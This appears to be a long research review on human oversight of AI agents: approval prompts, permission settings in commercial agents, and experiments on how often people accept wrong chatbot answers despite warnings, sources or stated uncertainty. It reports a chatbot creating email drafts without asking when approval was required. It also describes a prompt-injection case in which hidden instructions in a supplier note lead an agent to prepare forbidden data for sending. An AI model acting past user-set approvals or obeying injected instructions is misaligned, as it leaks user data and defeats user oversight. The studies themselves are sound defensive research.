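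A preview shows the effects of an action before it happens. For a file edit, this is a diff, which marks the lines the agent would add and remove. For an email, it could be the final text with the full list of recipients. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without a close look. This may be because careful people do both. A preview is also limited to what software can work out beforehand. It can list the files a command would delete, but it may not show that a colleague needs one of them.

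The last design lets the agent take actions that someone can still undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an email to the Drafts folder and notifies the user, who can look at it later. A mail program could hold a message for ten minutes, or a file manager could move files to the bin instead of erasing them. The user sees a notice only after the agent has acted, so the safeguard fails if nobody reads it in time.

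### What commercial agents offer

People want different things from an agent. A company might block it from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would frustrate a customer who books through a small travel agency, and it would be too loose for one who never wants the details shared. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) therefore looked at systems that let each user decide. It reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026, mostly research papers, and covered five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026.

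The proposals mainly aimed to require little from users, state permissions precisely and formally, and enforce them with ordinary, predictable code. None fully achieved all three aims. The commercial agents mostly fell short on each, and tended either to prompt the user often or to let a model decide with little explanation.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clearly labelled automated reviewer that was off by default, but users could only turn it on or off for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session.

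In the most troubling result, the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen that setting will reasonably assume that Claude has not acted if no approval prompt appeared. The only way to prevent unapproved drafts was to block the tool completely.

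The companies did better than the researchers in one respect, since most of their products let users change permissions later and only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' internal workings, and the products change quickly, so some of the faults may already be gone.

They agree with Wang and colleagues that users need control, but want software to enforce more of it without asking the user. They also point out that the user is sometimes the wrong person to ask, as when a customer wants a refund.

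### Approval based on consequences

An approval prompt that describes only the next action can hide what that action completes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

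The proposed approval screen starts with the user's original restriction, word for word, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the approve and deny buttons, the screen states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the records that support this statement. The screen does not label the transfer a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction. A separate monitor takes the facts from recorded tool calls, not from the agent's account of them.

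Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
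| The details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new arrangement may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

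The volunteers saw correct statements, but in practice the monitor has to find the problem first. In a separate test it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that there was too little evidence on the other six. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block what it can detect and sending people the cases where evidence is missing.

Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in the study. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people behave as they did there. Replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also turn away about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five more hours of people's time. The screen could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for calendar entries.

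### Which actions need approval

Designers mostly sort actions by whether they can be undone, how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was practical. An agent handles the 60% classed as low-risk, such as password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

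Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. An engineer can change the password again, but if the agent gave access to the wrong person, nobody can undo what that person has read.

Being able to undo an action reduces the cost of a mistake only if someone notices in time. If r is the chance of that, u is the cost of undoing the mistake and c is the loss if it stands, then

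average cost of a mistake = r × u + (1 − r) × c

Suppose an agent gets an action wrong once in 200 times, each mistake costs £200, and a person asked to approve the action first would catch 80% of the mistakes. Asking saves an average of 80p per action, and half a minute of the person's time at £13 an hour costs 11p. If the user can undo the action for £5 and notices 95% of mistakes in time, the average mistake costs £14.75 and asking saves only 6p, which is less than it costs. If the user notices only half of them, asking saves 41p and is worthwhile again.

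Five everyday actions might be sorted like this:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Cost of a mistake | Who is affected | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | Nothing to undo | Very low if the details stay private | The user | Go ahead and log it |
| Move a team meeting | Yes, if someone notices before it starts | Low | The user and colleagues | Go ahead and notify everyone |
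| Delete photos from a shared folder | Yes from the bin, no after permanent deletion | Possibly high | Everyone who uses the folder | Move them to the bin; ask before erasing |
| Email a client | No, once it has gone | Low to very high | The client and the user's employer | Ask, showing the text and recipients |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | No | The fare | Mainly the user | Ask, showing the price, dates and conditions |

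Whether an action needs approval can depend on the circumstances. Software might only need to notify the user when it books a flight with free cancellation for 24 hours, but it should ask before moving a meeting of 300 people.

Sorting actions by risk misses some mistakes that users care about. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. An agent that misreads "next Friday" and moves the team meeting to the wrong week would not need approval under the table above. Over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous, but pausing would catch this mistake only if the agent detected the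 ambiguity.

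## How often people accept wrong answers

If people noticed most wrong answers on their own, it would be enough to make users responsible for checking, and the other views would matter less. Researchers test this by deliberately giving people wrong answers and counting how many they accept, which is often more than half. But these experiments contain far more errors than most users encounter, so trusting a chatbot in daily life may be reasonable even if the same trust looks foolish in an experiment.

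### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each person tried to solve seven short puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

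Many participants could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model output either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way. Nobody had to open the chat or accept its answer.

In the first experiment, participants opened the assistant's chat for just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of the right answers they saw there and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Participants without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

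Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw. They overruled another 19.7% and found the right answer, and overruled the remaining 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

Shaw and Nave call following a wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the output without thinking it through. That is a strong reading of the data, because they classified each case by the final answer alone. Their count includes people who thought hard and found the explanation convincing, as well as people who would have written "10 cents" anyway. There must have been many in the second group, since people without an assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the wrong answers did. That is about 14 percentage points, which is still a lot for an assistant that people could ignore.

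The assistant also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, close to the 74.6% that people with no time limit followed. But they rarely had time to work out a better answer. In the pooled data, people under time pressure replaced only 6.2% of the wrong answers with correct ones.

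In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right. They overruled 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people got both.

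### Advisers with a track record

Feedback seems to have a large effect on how often people accept wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In three of the four experiments the adviser was always a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the last question it always disagreed with the participant.

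The table shows how often the model won people over on that last question.

| Last question | Feedback after each answer? | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
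| One the person had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

In the bottom two rows, the model always produced arguments for a wrong answer, so those figures measure overreliance directly. With feedback, people gave up a correct answer they felt sure of 21% of the time if the model had misled them before, and 67% of the time if it had been reliable. Learning which model to trust is sensible, but it made people more likely to accept a reliable model's wrong answers.

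Without feedback, participants learned nothing from the model's record. The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be due to chance. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting.

Some people kept following advice that they knew was poor. In the experiment behind the top row, participants rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice 61% of the time. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. The high figures in the table suggest that such general scepticism is not enough to make people catch errors.

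People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. This is some evidence against the argument that professionals can be left to check outputs in their own field, but it doesn't refute it, because expertise was self-rated and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

### Human advisers

People also believe wrong advice from other people, so part of this may not be specific to AI. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers who were also assigned an answer to argue for. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

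The difference was larger for wrong advice. On the last question, people accepted a wrong answer 63% of the time when the model argued for it and 33% of the time when a human adviser did. For right answers, the figures were 78% and 65%.

The human advisers were ordinary volunteers who often didn't know the subject and had to argue against their own view about half the time. They sometimes invented poor reasons even for correct answers. A customer would normally compare a chatbot with a trained clerk, but the experiment didn't measure how a clerk would have done.

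The result may also be limited to questions of fact. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to act on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do so in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

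Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI did this for 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model did it for 6%. In the experiments where people weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the model was available. So people with the model gave wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as to some they would have left blank. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

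Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In Study 3, where they reminded people of these stakes at every question, people with the model left 8% of the questions blank and got 16% right, while those without it left 41% blank and got 27% right. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents with the model and 3 cents without it.

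The money helped a little. People asked the model less often and got more answers right, but the improvement was smaller than the one from money and feedback combined in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results fit those of Jones and colleagues, who found that feedback made a large difference without any payment.

In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results, and wrong answers misled people just as much even though they hadn't sought them out.

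### Signs of overreliance

All of these experiments measured the final answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to log people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting as they worked. The 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with help from GPT-4. The researchers had planted errors in its output, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and had instructed the model to stand by them.

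Five patterns went with accepting more or fewer of the errors:

- When planning the trip, people who accepted many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who accepted few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully before they turned to the model.
- When ranking equipment, people who accepted many errors went back to the model for each item. The others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
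- In the article task, people who accepted many errors scrolled quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted in long passages, while the others edited specific places.
- Some people hesitated, typed and deleted a question, and then accepted the model's answer anyway.

The last of these groups had only nine people, all in one task, but it shows how doubt can fail to protect people. They suspected that something was wrong, but they checked with the same source that had made the error.

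Liu and colleagues hope that software could use such signs to step in while a person is still working. The evidence for that is thin so far. The patterns are correlations, and the researchers picked them out of 154 clusters of behaviour, so some may not appear again. Copying a whole paragraph is also sensible when the paragraph is right. The participants were told to use the model and had too little time to manage without it, so they probably all relied on it more than they would at home.

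### When it makes sense to follow

The main objection to this research is that it tests people under conditions they have no reason to expect. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone who always believes it will be right 95% of the time too. In an experiment where it is wrong half the time or more, the same person looks gullible. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and that nobody knows whether their effect would be as large if the advice were usually correct. When they tried some of their film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others.

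How accurate does a system have to be before following it is the better policy? Suppose that a person has to give an answer and can't look it up. If a is the share of the system's answers that are right and h is the share the person would get right alone, then always following beats always ignoring the system when

a > h

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the assistant was right about half the time. Someone who followed it blindly would therefore have done slightly better than someone working alone. Participants who had the assistant also did slightly better, averaging about 51% over the two kinds of puzzle. When participants were given money and feedback, those working alone got 64.2% right, and someone who followed the assistant blindly would have done worse than that.

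People can also try to follow the right answers and overrule the wrong ones. But they will overrule some right ones by accident, and the better the system is, the more this costs them. With o for overreliance and u for underreliance, as before, following everything is better than being selective when

a > (1 − o) / (1 − o + u)

In the first experiment, people accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers and overruled 7.3% of the right ones, so the threshold is about 73%. With money and feedback, they accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers and overruled 7.8% of the right ones, which raises the threshold to about 84%. Both thresholds are slightly too high, because some people who overruled a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one.

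So with a system that is right 95% of the time, even the paid participants would have been more accurate if they had copied every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, they would have corrected at most 21 of the 50 wrong ones and spoiled 74 of the 950 right ones. This assumes that they would overrule a better system's answers at the same rates, which they might not. Consistent with this estimate, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who worked with a language model were more accurate than the model alone, though they moved less towards its answers when those were wrong.

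The objection is therefore a good one, but there are several things it doesn't explain.

In the top row of the table above, most people followed the model's advice even though they had just seen it fail four times out of four. They had only two options, so they could have assumed the model was wrong again and picked the other one.

Another is that people often don't have to answer. If acting on a right answer gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing costs nothing, then acting is worthwhile only when

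a > L / (G + L)

For the film questions, where G and L were both 10 cents, the threshold was 50%, and the model's accuracy was far below that. If the customer with order A17 saves £10 worth of trouble by acting on a correct refund answer and loses £120 by acting on a wrong one, the chatbot has to be right more than 92% of the time before she should act without checking. A threshold of 60% or 70% might be fine for a film quiz, but in many of the decisions people bring to chatbots, as in hers, acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than acting on a right one does good.

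People usually don't know how accurate a model's answers to them will be. Its test score can be a poor guide, because people leave things out of their questions and misread the replies. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. This was partly because users did not always accept a model's correct suggestion.

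Even where it is rational for users to defer to a chatbot, that doesn't support the view that they should do the checking. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and questioning it isn't worth a customer's effort, she will also believe the 5% of answers that are wrong. Telling her that she should have checked doesn't make checking any more worthwhile, so somebody else has to catch those errors or bear the consequences.

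### Whether better models solve the problem

Wrong answers may remain a problem even as models make fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, argues that people spend less time looking for errors when they believe a model makes fewer of them. Under certain assumptions, this drop in checking cancels out the drop in errors.

As a simple example, suppose that each minute of checking finds half of the remaining errors, a missed error costs £120, and the checker's time is worth £13 an hour. Checking is worth the time until the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.26%. That takes about three minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time, and about two if a better model is wrong 1% of the time. The better model saves a minute, but about 0.26% of answers are still wrong after checking in both cases. Once the model's own error rate drops below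 0.26%, checking is no longer worth the time, and every further improvement in the model means fewer missed errors.

This is a model of someone who knows the error rate and responds to it perfectly. The result changes if errors get harder or easier to find as checking goes on. People who trust the system too much will stop checking earlier and miss more errors. The paper predicts that making outputs easier to verify would reduce both missed errors and time spent, whereas better accuracy would mostly save time.

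### The missing field evidence

Experiments with planted errors are not enough to establish how often people accept wrong answers. Researchers also need to measure the share that people accept in ordinary use, when errors are rare and people bear the consequences themselves.

Existing samples of real conversations are too small to estimate how often models make errors, let alone how often people notice them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 responses, of which only 12 contained factual claims. Nine of those 12 had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible and minor, and in two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

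A company like the shop could do much better, because it knows its own refund rules. If its chatbot answers 10,000 refund questions a month and 2% of the answers are wrong, checking the answers against its order records would reveal 200 wrong ones. The shop could then count how many of those customers acted on the answer, asked a member of staff or looked at the returns page. With 200 cases, it would know the share who acted to within about seven percentage points. It would have to record what each customer did before it corrected the mistake, and then correct it quickly.

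The audit should also separate small sums from large ones. If customers caught most of the errors that would have cost them £120 but accepted the £2 ones, that would be good evidence for leaving the checking to users. If they accepted both at the same rate, that would be good evidence against leaving it to them. Repeating the audit after the shop moved to a more accurate model would show whether fewer errors got through or customers had stopped checking.

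## Whether warnings, sources and stated uncertainty make people check

People may accept so many wrong answers partly because wrong answers look just like right ones. Interface designers therefore argue that people could rely on chatbots sensibly if each answer showed where it was weak and was easy to check. Microsoft's guidance for designers suggests warning users that an answer may be wrong with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It adds that such measures can backfire, so designers should test them on the people who will use the system.

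A test should measure scepticism, verification and reliance separately, but few studies do. All 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. When people accept fewer wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they checked more or just trusted the system less. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, which are among the easiest cues for an organisation to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Cues that make checking easier, such as links to sources, worked more reliably.

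### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a standard notice on 186 medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then saw an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. Students who also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no notice.

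The paper's title overstates this result. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so the notice had little trust to reduce. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, switching was not clearly a mistake. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the notice would affect people who trust a chatbot too much.

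A general warning may make people doubt AI without helping them find errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A notice under every answer, like the footer on the bot's post at Meta, does not show which answers are wrong.

Training is more thorough than a notice, but errors in a model's output can still mislead trained people. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could get ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could get error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

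### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional system called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

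| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the top row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

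The reason is probably that a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Participants rated how well each answer justified itself on a scale from 1 to 7. With an explanation but no links, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. A cue that is equally common with right and wrong answers should not change anyone's mind, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before × P(cue given right) / P(cue given wrong)

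Suppose a shop's chatbot is right nine times in ten, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a convincing explanation, reading one leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Now suppose the customer checks the returns page, which would seem to confirm 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. If the page seems to confirm the answer, the odds rise to about 86 to 1.

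The customer could have looked for the returns page herself, but a link makes checking quicker, and so worthwhile for more answers. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When an answer had links but no explanation, people clicked at least one link 28% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When a wrong answer had links, 37% of responses were correct if the person clicked, compared with 24% if they didn't. Most people still got the question wrong after clicking, and some of the gap may exist because more careful people clicked.

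Kim and colleagues used only real sources, which were mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could increase overreliance. People may not read even a good link. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer that linked to the correct rule. In a small pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only one of 21 people noticed an error that contradicted a source they could open from the answer.

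Explanations that contained a contradiction did help people reject wrong answers. In the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

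### The wording of uncertainty

The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". The last two phrases seem nearly equivalent but had quite different effects, though some of that gap may be noise. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were less confident in an answer after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and that the length of the explanation also affected their confidence.

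Because people respond so strongly to these phrases, the phrases need to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of a shop chatbot's 1,000 refund answers are wrong, and the model hedges on 15 of the wrong answers and 30 of the correct ones. A customer who checks only hedged answers will find an error in about one of every three. If the model hedged on 45 answers at random, only about one of them would be wrong, and customers would soon learn to ignore the hedges. Blanchard and colleagues report that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

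### Uncertainty about words, steps and whole answers

Software can also display uncertainty as numbers or colours. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays and, unusually, recorded whether people checked the answers. The 192 participants, mostly graduates with no medical job, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Everyone could open links in the model's answers or search the web.

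One group saw no stated uncertainty, and a second saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw red shading on individual words to which the model had given a low probability.

The shading made people agree with the model slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. It did not significantly change how much they checked. One possible reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A false sentence in familiar language can therefore have almost no red shading.

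People who saw the uncertainty diagram checked less. They clicked links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Their searches were better targeted, covering about a third of the wrong answers but only about 15% of the right ones. They also clicked links more often for wrong answers than for right ones, though still less often than people who saw no uncertainty.

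People who saw a single percentage reported checking just over half of the wrong answers and just under 40% of the right ones with a web search. The diagram and the single percentage were the only displays linked to significantly more checking of wrong answers than of right ones. The evidence for the single percentage is weak, because people who saw no uncertainty also reported searching somewhat more often when the answer was wrong, and people who saw the percentage reported using the links more often when the answer was right.

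None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. The uncertainty figures came from the same model as the answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such figures often understate uncertainty. Some people may have treated the diagram itself as a check. The questions were also hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

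### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged, and some saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. Others saw it with its uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning.

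These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance. People also seemed to reject more of the right advice, though chance could explain those increases. Only the disclaimer reduced both errors. That is a better result than other evidence on general warnings would suggest, but it is fragile. Neither improvement was clearly significant by itself, and the improvement in the ratio between right and wrong advice followed was only just significant. Bo and colleagues report 36 comparisons of this kind, so one or two could reach significance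 by luck. The disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio for the jars. People also saw the disclaimer only four times, and they may learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside resources, so people who read the disclaimer could not follow it. If the disclaimer helped, it must have made them more doubtful or made them think again, rather than led them to check another source.

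Leaving out the answer is one of an older group of designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. A simple version is to make people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Bo and colleagues did this with all participants, so even their comparison group had been made to reflect to some extent. The additions they tested might work differently for someone who asks a chatbot before trying to answer.

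### Saying where a system fails

A more specific warning could appear only on answers to the kinds of question a system often gets wrong. For example, the shop might warn customers that its chatbot is often wrong about faulty goods and leave its answers about opening hours unmarked.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested warnings about AI errors using simulated classifiers, not language models. The 225 participants were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task the AI did badly on two types of item, and some participants saw notes about this, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

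In Blanchard and colleagues' study, people with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the notes. The notes helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually got wrong. People who saw the AI's labels for these birds without a note did worse than people working alone, and the note removed that disadvantage. For the other five types of item, the notes made no significant difference. These results are more modest than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they call the approach promising and credit the notes with better error verification in all three tasks.

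### What the cues cost

Links can be worth adding even though they take time to use. Suppose a shop adds them to 1,000 short answers, 5% of which are wrong, and its customers behave like the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment who saw no explanations. The customers would accept about five fewer wrong answers and 59 more right ones, and would spend almost three and a half hours longer in total. That is about 12 seconds per answer, which seems reasonable if a wrong answer can cost someone £120.

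For cues that make people reject advice of every kind, the cost depends on how often the advice is right. If a is the share of right advice among the cases where a person at first disagrees, then

change in good decisions = (1 − a) × fall in overreliance − a × rise in underreliance

For the logic questions, highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points and raised underreliance by 14, so it improves decisions only if the advice is right less than about 56% of the time. If the advice were right 90% of the time, highlighting would lead to about 11 more bad decisions in every 100. Leaving out the answer stops helping once the advice is right about 70% of the time. Both thresholds are rough because the rises in underreliance are uncertain, but a cue that helps in an experiment where half the advice is wrong could easily do harm with a model that is right more often.

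Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three changes. Highlighting also led them to rate the advice as less accurate, and both highlighting and leaving out the answer slowed them down. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may therefore drop the ones that reduce overreliance.

Designing an assistant to satisfy its users may make them check its output less. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and planted violations of the stated requirements in two of the three responses each person saw. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept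 a violation in a part of the task that the questions had covered. Being asked about a flat's location, for example, may give people the impression that the assistant has dealt with everything related to location.

### The missing field trial

Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of how customers respond to errors from an organisation's own chatbot. A shop that audits its chatbot's answers could run such a study by randomly giving customers no cue, a general notice, or a link to the exact paragraph of its returns policy.

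To measure scepticism, the shop could ask a random sample of customers, right after the answer, how likely they think it is to be correct. It should not ask everyone, because the question itself may raise doubts. The audit would already record who opened the policy, contacted staff or acted on the answer. The shop could later ask those who opened the policy what rule they found. If many of them still believed the wrong answer, the shop would need to rewrite the policy.

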